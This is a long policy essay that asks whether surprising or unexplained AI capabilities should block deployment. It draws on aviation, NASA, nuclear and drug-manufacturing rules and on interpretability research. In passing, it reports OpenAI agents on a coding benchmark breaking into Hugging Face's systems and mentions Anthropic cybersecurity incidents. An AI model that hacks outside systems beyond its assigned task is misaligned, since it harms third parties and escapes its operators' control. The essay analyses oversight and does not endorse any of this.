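# Should Developers' Sense of Magic in an AI Model Count as a Warning Sign Before Deployment?

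## What do developers mean when they call a model magic?

Large language models are programs that produce text, code and other output by repeatedly predicting what should come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. The companies that build these models say they cannot explain everything the models do, and some of their leaders have called the results magic. In aviation, spaceflight, nuclear power and drug manufacturing, unexplained behaviour can delay a flight, a reactor restart or a drug shipment. Whether it should also delay the release of an AI model is a policy question, and the word "magic" is an awkward starting point for answering it because people use it to mean quite different things.

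### Grown, then tested

Programmers write ordinary software line by line. As the news site Axios wrote in its *Behind the Curtain* column in 2025, Microsoft Word does precisely what its engineers built it to do. A language model instead starts as a neural network, a huge collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. The largest models had up to a trillion of them by early 2024, according to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why*. During training, a program feeds the network a stretch of text, compares its guess at the next word with the real one, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Later rounds of training reward the kinds of answers that human reviewers prefer.

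Developers choose the data, the design of the network and the rewards, but not what the numbers inside the network come to encode. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes AI in *An Alien Mind* (2026) as "grown more than designed". The blog essay *LLMs are weird, man* gives the number two as an example. An engineer can state exactly how a computer stores a two, but the essayist could not say how Claude or a human brain encodes two as a concept. Interpretability, the research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings, has found what Pachocki calls "little mechanisms" but has not produced a full description of the model.

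Since nobody specified the model's abilities in advance, its developers have to discover them by running evaluations. An evaluation is a test, before or after release, of what a model can do or tends to do. A capability is something a model can do when prompted well and given suitable tools, while a propensity is what it tends to do when left to choose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a capability of its model GPT-6 Astra, which "with the right tools and access" can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a coding benchmark broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. The break-in required a capability, and doing it when the assignment was a benchmark points to a propensity.

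Clean evaluation results are limited evidence that a model is reliable. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's testing, and six days later expanded its warning about the alignment tests, which check whether a model keeps to the goals its makers intended. The company wrote that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

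Deployment means putting a model to use, either publicly, by offering it to customers, or internally, within the company that built it. A rule that covers only public deployment would let a developer run a puzzling model on its own computers indefinitely, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that was still in testing.

### What the speakers were reporting

Sometimes "magic" expresses awe. In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote of GPT-4.5 that "there's a magic to it I haven't felt before". Axios reported in *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* that Altman also called it the first model that felt to him like talking to a thoughtful person. He was describing how a conversation felt, and did not say that the model had done anything OpenAI failed to predict or its engineers couldn't explain. Someone who understood every parameter could have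 felt the same awe.

Other researchers have meant that nobody knows why the methods work, or, as *LLMs are weird, man* puts it, "I have no idea how it even works". In an interview quoted by Campolo and Crawford (2020) in *Enchanted Determinism*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called deep learning, the technique behind today's models, "still a kind of magic". Ali Rahimi of Google said in 2017, while accepting an award at the field's main conference, that machine learning had become "alchemy". *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) summarises the speech as saying that the field relied more and more on tricks that work well but that researchers understand very poorly. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Noam Shazeer, also of Google, showed that certain changes to a network's layers improved its results, but offered no explanation and jokingly credited "divine benevolence".

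Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied angrily to Rahimi's speech in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the charge of alchemy insulting and wrong. LeCun argued that working devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics, and that a preference for methods with tidy proofs had already led the field to abandon neural networks for more than ten years. This is a good argument about what researchers should study, but it does not settle what companies should release, which the two were not debating.

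Third, developers can call a model magic because they did not predict what it would be able to do. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then on secondment to OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review in 2024 that the magic for him was that a model could learn to solve maths problems in English, then see some French literature, and from that solve maths problems in French. He thought statistics could not account for this, and said it was hard even in hindsight to say why certain capabilities had appeared when they did. Lauro Langosco of the University of Cambridge said nobody would know what GPT-5 could do until OpenAI had trained and tested it.

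Alicia Curth, who studies statistics at Cambridge, told the same magazine that the idea of machine learning as magic that defies established laws "didn't sit very well" with her. Some of the mysteries may come from how researchers measure models. Her team re-examined a well-known pattern in which models seem to get better, then worse, then better again as they grow. They concluded that the pattern came from using the number of parameters to measure a model's complexity, and that a better measure might bring large models back in line with classical statistics.

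The most quoted use of the word is harder to classify. In March 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, used the phrase "recipe for producing magic" to describe how the company builds its GPT models, and called GPT-4 the latest manifestation of it. Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, thought such terms seemed designed to avoid serious discussion of how the model works. When Kahn asked how OpenAI got GPT-4 to invent fewer facts, Sutskever answered, "We just teach it not to hallucinate." Two of his colleagues gave more detail. Pachocki, then a member of the technical staff, attributed part of the improvement to a larger model and more data. Ryan Lowe, who co-led the alignment team, described about six months of further training that used human ratings of the model's answers, extra examples of accurate question-answering,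 and practice conversations GPT-4 had generated.

So OpenAI could explain part of what its chief scientist was calling magic, but it withheld much of the explanation. Sutskever told Kahn this was mainly because of competition. He defended the release by citing safeguards, terms of use, monitoring and better scores on safety measures, and did not cite any understanding of how the model worked.

By September 2026 the tone had changed. Two days before Astra's public deployment, Altman wrote that "no one fully understands the consequences of this", a line that VandeHei and Allen quote. He was writing about what very capable AI will do to the world, not about how a model works, and he did not call the model magic. According to TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* (2026), he said in the same post that caution was warranted. In a passage that Reece reproduces in *Astra*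 (2026), Altman explained that he was going ahead because the world needs to see how models perform in real use and will need aligned AI to manage what comes later. The next day Altman told Axios (2026) that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", and that he suspected progress on alignment and safety would set OpenAI's pace from then on.

Pachocki's essay, published three days after the release, is more useful for drafting a rule. He wrote that large training runs are experiments and that "we are sometimes surprised by their results". He also wrote that the results get harder to interpret as the systems grow more capable, and that it is becoming harder to tell how capable a model is. These statements are about forecasts and mechanisms, and an outsider with access to OpenAI's records could in principle check them.

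### The case against enchantment

Campolo and Crawford think that talk of magic is itself harmful. They use the term "enchanted determinism" for talk that presents deep learning as magical and beyond present science, yet accurate enough to reveal people's identities, emotions and character. People can then cite a system's accuracy to justify using it, while its makers can cite its mystery to claim they couldn't have known when something goes wrong. Unlike ordinary hype, which covers up shortcomings, enchantment arises when a system succeeds, at least by its makers' own measure.

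One of Campolo and Crawford's examples is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. A reporter called one of its moves beautiful and its talents mysterious, although it had reached the move by mathematical optimisation after training on a massive set of past games. A more troubling example is a 2018 study in which two Stanford researchers reported that a network could identify sexual orientation from a photograph of a face, with 81% accuracy for men. The researchers found it difficult to explain why. Campolo and Crawford object that the accuracy figure took the place of a causal explanation and drew attention away from whether anyone should build such a thing.

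Their article interprets texts and cases, mostly about classifiers and game-playing programs, and does not measure whether any company escaped liability by sounding mystical. Still, Kahn's interview with Sutskever fits the pattern fairly well. If calling a model magic began to cost developers money, they would stop using the word, so a rule would have to depend on something they can't change by choosing different words.

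### What would count as an explanation

Suppose a developer trains a model on general text, with no lessons in arithmetic, and finds afterwards that it can add four-digit numbers.

A developer has an **explanation by forecast** if it predicted the capability with a stated margin of error. For example, it might have given addition problems to a series of smaller models, fitted a curve to their scores, and predicted that the new model would get 80% right, give or take five points. (A scaling law is a similar fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, data or computing power.) If the new model then scores 82%, the developer has explained the capability in this sense, even if it knows nothing about how the model adds.

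An **explanation by training** traces the capability to particular data, rewards or design changes. If a model can do arithmetic that nobody set out to teach it, engineers might find many shop receipts and school worksheets in the training text, train a second model without them, and see the skill disappear.

An **explanation by mechanism** identifies the computation inside the model that produces the capability, and tests it. Researchers might find one group of internal units that estimates the size of the answer and another that works out the final digit. They could then switch off the second group and check whether only the final digits go wrong.

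Forecasting a skill gives developers time to prepare safeguards, which matters little for addition but a good deal for hacking. Knowing which training material produced a skill helps them remove it or guess what else the model learned from that material. Knowing the mechanism is the best guide to whether the skill will hold up in untested conditions, because a model that has learned a general method of adding will handle longer numbers, while one that relies on a shortcut may not.

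Developers can explain much of a result and still not have predicted it. MIT Technology Review reports that Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards of OpenAI were trying to find out how many examples of addition a language model needs before it can add any two numbers. Their models memorised the examples and failed on new sums. Then the researchers accidentally left some runs going for days instead of hours, and came back to find that the models could add. The models had been taught this skill, since they had seen sums all along, and the long training run explains a good part of the result, but nobody had forecast it.

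A capability is unexplained if it lacks at least one of the three explanations, and the term is of little use unless the speaker says which one is missing. If Pachocki is right that a model's overall action cannot be fully described, a great many capabilities of large models lack an explanation by mechanism, and a rule against "unexplained" capabilities in general would cover almost all capabilities.

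"Surprise" also needs a careful definition. In the strict sense, a surprise is a result outside what somebody forecast, so a researcher's feeling of astonishment, however well founded, does not count as one on its own. By this definition, a developer that never writes down a forecast can never be surprised, so any rule about surprises would first have to require forecasts.

### Three strengths of rule

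The mildest rule would make developers record the surprise. In the arithmetic case, the company would file its forecast, the actual score and the difference between them, perhaps with a regulator, and then proceed. This would take little effort, and over several models it would show how good the company's forecasts are.

A stronger rule would treat the surprise as a trigger, a finding that obliges the developer to investigate or test further. Engineers who discovered that a model could unexpectedly do addition would have to check what else it had learned without their noticing. If the surprise were a fault, they might have to look for its root cause, the underlying problem whose removal would keep the fault from recurring. Release could still go ahead on schedule if they found nothing bad.

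The strongest version is a gate, a condition that a developer must meet before deploying the model. The developer would have to explain the capability first, and the rule would have to specify which kind of explanation counts and whether the gate covers internal deployment. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has proposed something in this direction, with evaluations of how well developers understand their models. Gates don't have to require an explanation. When Astra reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking ability, the company strengthened its protections and released the model, basing the decision on how much the model could do and how well OpenAI had contained it.

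Unexpected abilities range from harmless ones, such as addition, to ones that would be a sensible reason to hold a model back, such as breaking into power stations. Most will fall somewhere between. Whether a rule is justified may therefore depend on how strict it is, since a reason too weak to justify keeping a model from the public may be enough to justify another week of tests.

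## How does safety-critical engineering treat behaviour nobody can explain?

Aviation, spaceflight, nuclear power and drug manufacturing all have rules about behaviour that nobody can explain. Most of these rules require an investigation but don't automatically stop the work from going ahead. If the investigation finds no cause, a manager can often accept the risk and proceed. How hard it is to proceed depends mainly on how much damage the fault could do and how likely it is to come back.

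### Code that nobody asked for

Aviation has one of the strictest rules, and it applies before anything has gone wrong. Makers of aircraft software generally follow the DO-178C standard to get their products approved. It sorts software into five levels, from A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, to E, where a failure would not affect safety. In *AC 20-115D* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration advises applicants to satisfy every objective for their software's level. Level A has 71 objectives and level D has 26.

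Many of the objectives concern tracing. Suppose an aircraft needs its autopilot to disconnect when the pilot pulls hard on the controls. Engineers break that need down into detailed software requirements, then link each requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. They also have to trace each piece of code back to the requirement that justifies it. The consultancy AFuzion explains in *DO-178 & DO-254 Traceability* that simpler tracing doesn't let engineers isolate extraneous code.

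Engineers get a second chance to find such code during testing. They write tests from the requirements alone, run them, and record which parts of the program ran. If some code didn't run because the tests or requirements were incomplete, they add what is missing. If the code serves no requirement, they remove it and check what else the removal affects. Some code is there on purpose but should stay switched off, such as a feature meant for another aircraft. For this code, DO-178B, the previous version of the standard, calls for a description of how the developers ensure that nobody can enable it, according to an extract in Johnson's *Software Development*.

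Programmers can still add functions that no higher-level requirement mentions, such as a check for out-of-date sensor readings. They have to write down each addition as its own requirement and pass it to the people who assess the aircraft's safety. So the standard allows behaviour that nobody originally asked for, as long as someone has described it and someone else has considered what it could do.

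### How NASA grades an unknown cause

Spacecraft engineers often have to accept failures they can't fully explain, because hardware can fail once in a test and never again. NASA's *Risk Rating of Problem/Failure Reports* describes how the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs many of NASA's planetary missions, gives every failure report two scores. The first rates how bad the failure would have been in flight, from 1 (negligible) to 3 (major), ignoring any backup equipment. The second rates how well the engineers understand the cause and trust the fix.

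| Score for cause and fix | Cause | Fix | "Red Flag" if the failure's effect scores 2 or 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known | Certain | No |
| 2 | Unknown | Certain | No |
| 3 | Known | Uncertain | Yes |
| 4 | Unknown | Uncertain | Yes |

A problem gets a red flag when engineers doubt the fix. If a radio resets itself during a test and nobody can find out why, the engineers might replace the whole radio, satisfy themselves that the problem has gone, and score it a 2, which avoids a red flag. A radio with a well-understood fault still gets a red flag if they can't be sure that the repair will hold.

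A mission can still launch with a red flag. The project manager signs the report to accept the remaining risk, as does the contractor's project manager if there is one, and the report comes up again at the reviews before shipping and launch. Fewer than 5% of reports get a red flag, so the list is short enough for managers to read. NASA's *Pre-Flight Problem/Failure Reporting Procedures* (1996) describes a similar system at Goddard Space Flight Center, where the project manager may not delegate the signature.

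At JPL, systems engineers review every problem report with an unknown cause, and reliability specialists then check it again, because contractors might rate their own failures too leniently. According to NASA's *Problem/Failure Report Independent Review/Approval*, these reviews changed the risk rating of 25% of the contractors' reports on one mission, and a quarter of the changed reports were significant or red-flag cases. The document does not give the number of reports or how many ratings went up, so this is decent evidence that outside reviewers disagree with contractors, but weaker evidence that contractors are lenient.

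Goddard now defines a red flag more broadly. Under Leitner's *Guideline for Forming and Operating Failure Review Boards and Anomaly Review Boards* (2019), an undetermined root cause is a red flag by itself, however good the fix looks, and so is a failure that engineers can't reproduce. The guideline, which isn't binding, recommends that a board that can't find the cause should state why, summarise what it tried, list the explanations it hasn't ruled out, and say whether it is reporting a risk. The project's risk board then decides what to do about any risk. Leitner also advises investigators to look for evidence against their favourite explanation, since first theories often turn out to be wrong.

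Not knowing a cause is also a matter of degree. *Failure Review Board Guidance Document* (Hecht, 2011), written with the main US space contractors, gives the example of a bad solder joint. Investigators who find the joint know the direct cause of the failure, even if they never learn whether to blame the technician's training, a faulty soldering iron or a design that made the joint hard to see. They are in a much better position than investigators who never find the joint. If investigators can't find even the direct cause, Hecht recommends taking the case to a board of senior people from outside the project, unless the failure is very minor. He also warns that a fault's disappearance doesn't prove the repair worked.

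NASA lost a satellite when it launched again after a failure nobody could explain. In 2009 a Taurus XL rocket failed to shed the covering that protects its cargo during launch, and a climate satellite was lost. Investigators found several possible causes but could not settle on one, and the rocket's builder changed the system for pushing the covering off. In 2011 the next Taurus XL failed in the same way, destroying the Glory satellite in a mission that cost $424 million. A second panel could not determine why the covering had stuck either, as Claims Journal's *Failure of NASA Climate Satellite Unknown* (2013) reported. In 2019 NASA announced that a supplier had falsified test results for the aluminium used in the covering's joints. The first failure seems to have been a 4 on JPL's scale, though people treated it as a 2.

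### Reactors and drug batches

Two US nuclear rules have firmer wording, and neither gives a manager the option of signing for an unknown cause. Appendix B to Part 50 of the nuclear regulations, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets quality standards for the equipment that prevents or limits accidents. Its Criterion XVI requires a plant's operator to promptly find and correct any "condition adverse to quality", such as a defective part. If the condition is significant, the operator must also make sure that someone determines the cause and acts to prevent a repetition. *Corrective action*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), uses almost the same words for the transport of radioactive material.

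However, Criterion XVI does not require a reactor to shut down while the search goes on. Other licence conditions, mostly about whether safety equipment still works, determine that. The closest thing to a requirement to investigate before operating applies after an unplanned shutdown, and the NRC tightened it after two failures at the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983. The automatic shutdown system failed, but an operator happened to shut the reactor down by hand at almost the same moment, so nobody noticed and the plant started up again. Three days later the system failed again. In Generic Letter 83-28, the NRC then required operators to show how they would analyse every unplanned shutdown and establish that it was safe to restart.

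Drug manufacturing has the rule that sounds most like one about surprises. Section 211.192 of the US drug regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Production record review*, requires a factory's quality control unit to review each batch's records before release. The factory must thoroughly investigate "any unexplained discrepancy", even if the batch has already gone out, and must extend the investigation to other batches of the same drug (Code of Federal Regulations, *Production record review*, 2019). The quality control unit has the authority to reject a batch, and it must also check that any errors "have been fully investigated" (eCFR).

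A discrepancy can require investigation even if it isn't a defect. Before production starts, a drug manufacturer sets a minimum and maximum yield as percentages of what the ingredients should produce in theory. Suppose the ingredients should make 100,000 tablets and the maximum is 102%. If the factory makes 104,000, it has to investigate, even though every tablet may be fine and it has more to sell. The FDA, which enforces this rule, takes the same approach to waste. If a batch produces more waste than usual, the manufacturer may need to find out why and assess what it means for quality.

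The rule requires an investigation but does not require that it find a cause. When a laboratory test gives a bad result that nobody can explain, FDA guidance leaves the decision on the batch to the quality unit, which must give that result full consideration. In most cases, then, the rule only triggers an investigation, though the quality unit can refuse to release the product.

### Challenger's O-rings

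The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of its two booster rockets. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage them, but engineers found erosion on an O-ring after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, and after several later flights. They could partly explain the erosion but could not reliably predict how bad it would be on the next flight.

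In July 1985 NASA made the O-ring problem a formal constraint on launches, which meant that somebody had to resolve or waive it before each flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, waived it six times in a row. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that *Challenger*'s last flight went ahead with no record of a waiver, or even of the constraint. The night before that flight, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against launching in cold weather. They had suggestive data but no proof, and their managers overruled them after NASA officials objected.

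The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission and wrote an appendix to its report. On one flight, gas had eroded an O-ring to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and officials had described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman thought this was nonsense, because a bridge designed to carry a load without cracking has no safety factor if that load cracks a beam a third of the way through. He wrote, "Erosion was a clue that something was wrong." Earlier flights had returned safely, but he thought this was no more reassuring than surviving the first pull of the trigger in Russian roulette.

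He also criticised how engineers had forecast the erosion. They had fitted a formula to data from a similar material. In the formula, erosion rose as the 0.58 power of the heat, and they chose 0.58 because it gave the closest fit. Some data points were twice as high as the curve and others half as high, so erosion of twice the predicted amount should not have surprised anyone. A precise forecast can still fail as an explanation if nobody pays attention to its margin of error.

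The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the decision to launch and concluded, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), that the managers had mostly followed the rules. Each time the O-rings eroded, engineers and managers analysed the damage, found a reason to consider it acceptable, and recorded the decision in the proper way. They then judged the next flight by the new standard. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". It is a problem for any rule that lets people accept unexplained results one case at a time, because each decision can look reasonable when it is made.

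### Starliner and Artemis

Thrusters on Boeing's Starliner capsule failed on both of its uncrewed test flights, in 2019 and 2022. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote in February 2026 that the investigations often stopped before finding the cause, and that people sometimes simply accepted the issue "as an unexplained anomaly". The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes his letter and describes the investigation report released with it. Tests before the 2019 flight had already shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their approved limits. NASA accepted the risk without settling whether they would, and in June 2024 it launched the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams on Starliner.

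Five thrusters failed as the Starliner capsule approached the International Space Station, and for a while it could not move forward to dock. The team recovered four of them and the astronauts got aboard the station. NASA then had to decide whether they should come home in the same capsule. On 24 August its leaders chose to bring Starliner back empty, so as not to accept "more risk than necessary for its crew" (NASA, 2024). According to a statement quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, "uncertainty and lack of expert concurrence" meant that returning with the crew aboard fell short of the agency's safety requirements. In this case, NASA kept the crew off the capsule because experts couldn't agree that it was safe, even though nobody had shown that it would fail.

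Starliner landed safely, but another thruster failed on the way down, this one in the crew module. The investigators wrote that losing the one remaining backup would have killed anyone aboard. It was easier for NASA to be cautious in August than in June, because a SpaceX capsule could bring the astronauts home. They got back in March 2025, after 286 days in space.

The investigators interviewed 66 people about how these decisions were made. Some felt that NASA had to show the spacecraft was unsafe, rather than Boeing having to show it was safe. The Thiokol engineers had faced much the same demand in 1986. The schedule added pressure, as the programme spent 41 months of the five years before the crewed flight within six months of a planned launch. NASA admitted in its announcement that wanting two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced its engineering decisions.

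In February 2026, when the root cause was still unknown, Isaacman said NASA would not put another crew on Starliner until "technical causes are understood and corrected", according to WLRN. By September, investigators had blamed the failures during the approach on Teflon parts in the fuel valves that bulged and restricted the flow, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year* (2026). Boeing is redesigning those parts. The next flight will carry only cargo, in January 2027, and astronauts will not fly until the middle of 2028, according to Emily B's *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (2026). NASA's condition applies only to crewed flights, so an uncrewed flight can go first and help the engineers find out whether their explanation and fixes are right.

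NASA did wait for a cause with the Orion capsule, which flew around the Moon without a crew on the Artemis I mission in 2022. Its heat shield is meant to char and wear away gradually during re-entry, but pieces of the charred layer broke off in 103 places. The cabin temperature stayed comfortable, so astronauts would have survived. NASA had treated similar evidence as reassuring with the O-rings, but this time its engineers spent about two years reproducing the damage on the ground.

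In December 2024 NASA announced that trapped gas had cracked Orion's heat shield. Orion dips into the atmosphere, rises out of it and then comes down for good. Between the dips, the inside of the shield stayed hot enough to give off gas, which could not escape through the outer layer, so pressure built up and cracked it. NASA's leaders decided to keep the shield already fitted for the next mission, Artemis II, and to change the capsule's path so that the gas would have less time to build up. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut, publicly disputed that NASA understood the problem well enough to fly people.

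Four astronauts made the flight and splashed down on 10 April 2026. NASA (2026) reported in October that the shield had performed as expected. It had lost charred material in nine places, according to EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026). That is what we would expect if the gas explanation is right. But this was only one flight, on a different path from the one that caused the damage, so it can't show that the shield is sound under the original conditions. NASA could fly without building a new shield because its engineers understood the mechanism and so knew which part of the journey to change.

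### Medicines that nobody fully understands

Drug regulators are much more willing to accept a different kind of ignorance. A manufacturer does not have to know how a new medicine works to get FDA approval, but it does need substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that the medicine is effective for its intended use, and enough evidence that it is safe. If the mechanism is unknown, US rules require the label to state this. The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970, and its label still describes its mechanism as unknown. People had been taking aspirin for more than 70 years when the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation.

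The FDA will let a company sell lithium tablets without knowing what lithium does in the brain, but if the factory makes 4% more tablets than it should, someone has to investigate why. These rules are compatible because the trials showed that tablets made in a certain way help people with mania, whether or not anyone understands the chemistry. That result still applies to the next batch if the factory makes it the same way. An odd yield is a reason to doubt that it did, and the new tablets may differ from the ones the researchers tested.

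Something has an **unexplained mechanism** when it does what people expect but nobody knows how, as with lithium's effect on mania. An **unexplained departure** occurs when something violates its specification, or some other written expectation, and nobody knows why. The eroded O-rings, Starliner's thrusters and Orion's heat shield were all departures. Even a small departure can matter because it casts doubt on the evidence that people were relying on. The industries that take departures so seriously accept considerable ignorance about mechanisms, provided that the product has passed the right tests.

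### Which of these is an unexpected capability?

A general-purpose language model has no full specification, since its makers sell it for writing, programming, translation and any other use customers find. Applying DO-178C's test to it would not help, because engineers can't trace any of its parameters back to a requirement. The entire network would count as code without a requirement, even the parts that produce good grammar.

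Surprising propensities are fairly easy to classify because developers write down how they want their models to behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. The break-in at Hugging Face was a departure from intended behaviour by any sensible standard. The ability to break in is harder to classify, because a company that sells a model for security work may want it to have that ability.

In the earlier example, a model can add although nobody taught it to. Nobody promised that it could or couldn't, and if the developer made no forecast either, the result doesn't contradict one. The only remaining concern is that the mechanism is unexplained, which alone would not delay a medicine's approval. The comparison is a little too favourable to the model, because doctors mostly prescribe lithium for illnesses in which researchers have studied it, while customers will try the model on tasks that nobody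 has tested.

Now suppose the developer had forecast that the model would get 10% of the sums right, give or take five points, and it gets 80%. This is much more like the factory with too many tablets, because the people who know the process best wrote down a range and the result is well outside it. It doesn't matter that the result is better than forecast, since extra tablets may mean that someone has mixed up two batches, and a high score may mean that the answers were in the training data. If the skill is real, the developer has misjudged what its training produces and should recheck its forecasts about more dangerous skills.

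Space engineers, according to Hecht, call a result "out of family" when a part meets all its requirements but behaves differently enough from earlier tests to deserve attention. The difference could be an early sign that something in the manufacturing process has drifted. Whether anyone convenes a review depends largely on how well the lead engineers know the system. A developer could compare a new model with its predecessors in the same way, without a full specification or even a formal forecast.

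This approach is weak because the family can change. After O-rings had eroded on several shuttle flights, NASA came to treat a little erosion as normal, and a developer whose last four models all did something unexpected may start to treat that as normal too. Writing down a forecast before training makes it harder to get used to surprises, unless the developer widens the forecast's margin every time.

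## How much of what a model does can its developers explain?

Developers can explain only a small part of what their models do, and mostly for short, simple tasks. A skilled researcher can spend hours looking for the mechanism behind a model's response to a single prompt, and the attempt usually fails. Tracing a skill to its training is much harder when the model picked it up from general text than when engineers taught it on purpose.

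### Tracing a behaviour through the model

When a model processes a word, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which researchers call the layer's activity. The units that produce these numbers, called neurons, are hard to interpret because many respond to several seemingly unrelated things. In Inception v1, an early image-recognition model, one neuron responded to both cars and cats. The usual theory is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons and use each neuron for many concepts.

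Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the activity that stand for something, such as Texas or a rhyme. A direction is a particular mixture of neurons. One common tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activity *x* as a sum of features:

*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is the direction of one feature, and each *a* measures how active that feature is. There may be hundreds of thousands of features, but training pushes nearly all the *a*'s to zero for any given word, leaving perhaps a few dozen to interpret. Researchers name each feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. The sum never matches the activity exactly, and nobody can interpret the remainder.

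The next step is to link the features into a circuit that leads from the prompt to the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a replacement model, in which 30 million features imitate Haiku's neurons. For each prompt, they calculated how strongly the features influenced one another, removed the weak links and grouped similar features by hand. They did not replace the attention layers, which move information from one word to another, so their circuits can't show why information went where it did.

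In one prompt, the researchers asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the circuit, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The circuit came from the replacement model, so it was only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, they altered activity inside Haiku. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and changed the output to other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California features changed it to "Sacramento". The researchers had labelled and grouped the features before measuring these effects, which made it harder to adjust the explanation to fit the results.

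Researchers can also test for causes without finding features first. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a method called activation patching. A researcher runs the model on a sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is, saves the activity of one component, and pastes it into a run about the Colosseum. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that component helps determine the answer. This shows more about where in the model something happens than about how it happens.

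### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the answer. In this path, a feature for adding something near 57 feeds a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. The other path works out only the last digit, using a feature that acts like an entry in a memorised table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

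When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They found no sign of this method in the circuit. The model had learned to describe addition from text in which people describe it, and had learned to do addition separately. So asking the model doesn't give a developer an explanation by mechanism.

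The table feature for 6 and 9 also turned up in places that don't look like arithmetic, such as a list of academic citations. The journal *Polymer* published its 36th volume in 1995, and the model can get the year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 plus 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is strong evidence that the model uses the feature to add, because the hypothesis predicted a particular wrong answer. The researchers still could not explain how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

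The explanation also covers a limited range, because the researchers mapped the addition features using numbers from 0 to 99. A table of last digits plus a rough estimate may not be enough to add ten-digit numbers, and someone would have to trace how the model adds those separately.

Addition is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their circuits gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter" of the prompts they tried. This was their own judgement, and they chose their published examples from the successes. They write that even in those examples they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. In about half of the poems they examined, they found that Haiku picked a rhyming word before it started writing the line that would end with it. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the tools may have missed the planning.

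When the method works, an experienced researcher can usually understand a circuit within an hour or two, though testing it can take longer. But each circuit explains only how the model chose one word or part of a word. At an hour per word, explaining a 10,000-word hacking attempt would take about five working years. AI agents can do some of this work, and many of the words would be routine, but a short sum is still a very favourable case for this method.

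### Tracing a behaviour to its training

Data attribution means tracing a behaviour to particular training examples. Retraining without the suspect examples is practical for small models, but fully retraining a leading model for every puzzling skill would be far too expensive. Researchers can instead estimate how the model would have changed if one example had been given slightly more weight, or run the experiment on a smaller model and hope that the result holds for the larger one.

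Researchers can also save copies of a model during training and look for the moment when a mechanism forms. The best-known case is the induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts whatever followed it last time. According to Kendiukhov, researchers who studied 34 models found that every model with more than one layer abruptly got better at using earlier text after training on roughly 2.5 to 5 billion words and word fragments, and that induction heads formed at the same time. This is good evidence of when the skill appeared and which circuit was responsible, but it does not identify the training examples that produced it.

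Developers can trace a behaviour to its cause more easily when the cause lies in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows the main run. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, auditors investigated why it sometimes replied in Russian for no apparent reason. They used a tool in which one network describes a model's internal activity in words and another tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. If the second network succeeds, the description must contain much of the information in the original activity. The tool led them to malformed fine-tuning data, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*. This is close to what an engineer would call a root cause, since the company could correct the data.

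Anthropic had less success explaining more serious behaviour. It investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its models but could not identify a single root cause. It found that the biased reasoning involved was less common in later models and hypothesised, with some supporting evidence, that changes to their training were responsible. Anthropic had access to the models and its own training records, which is more than an outside investigator would normally get.

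### The aftermath of emergent misalignment

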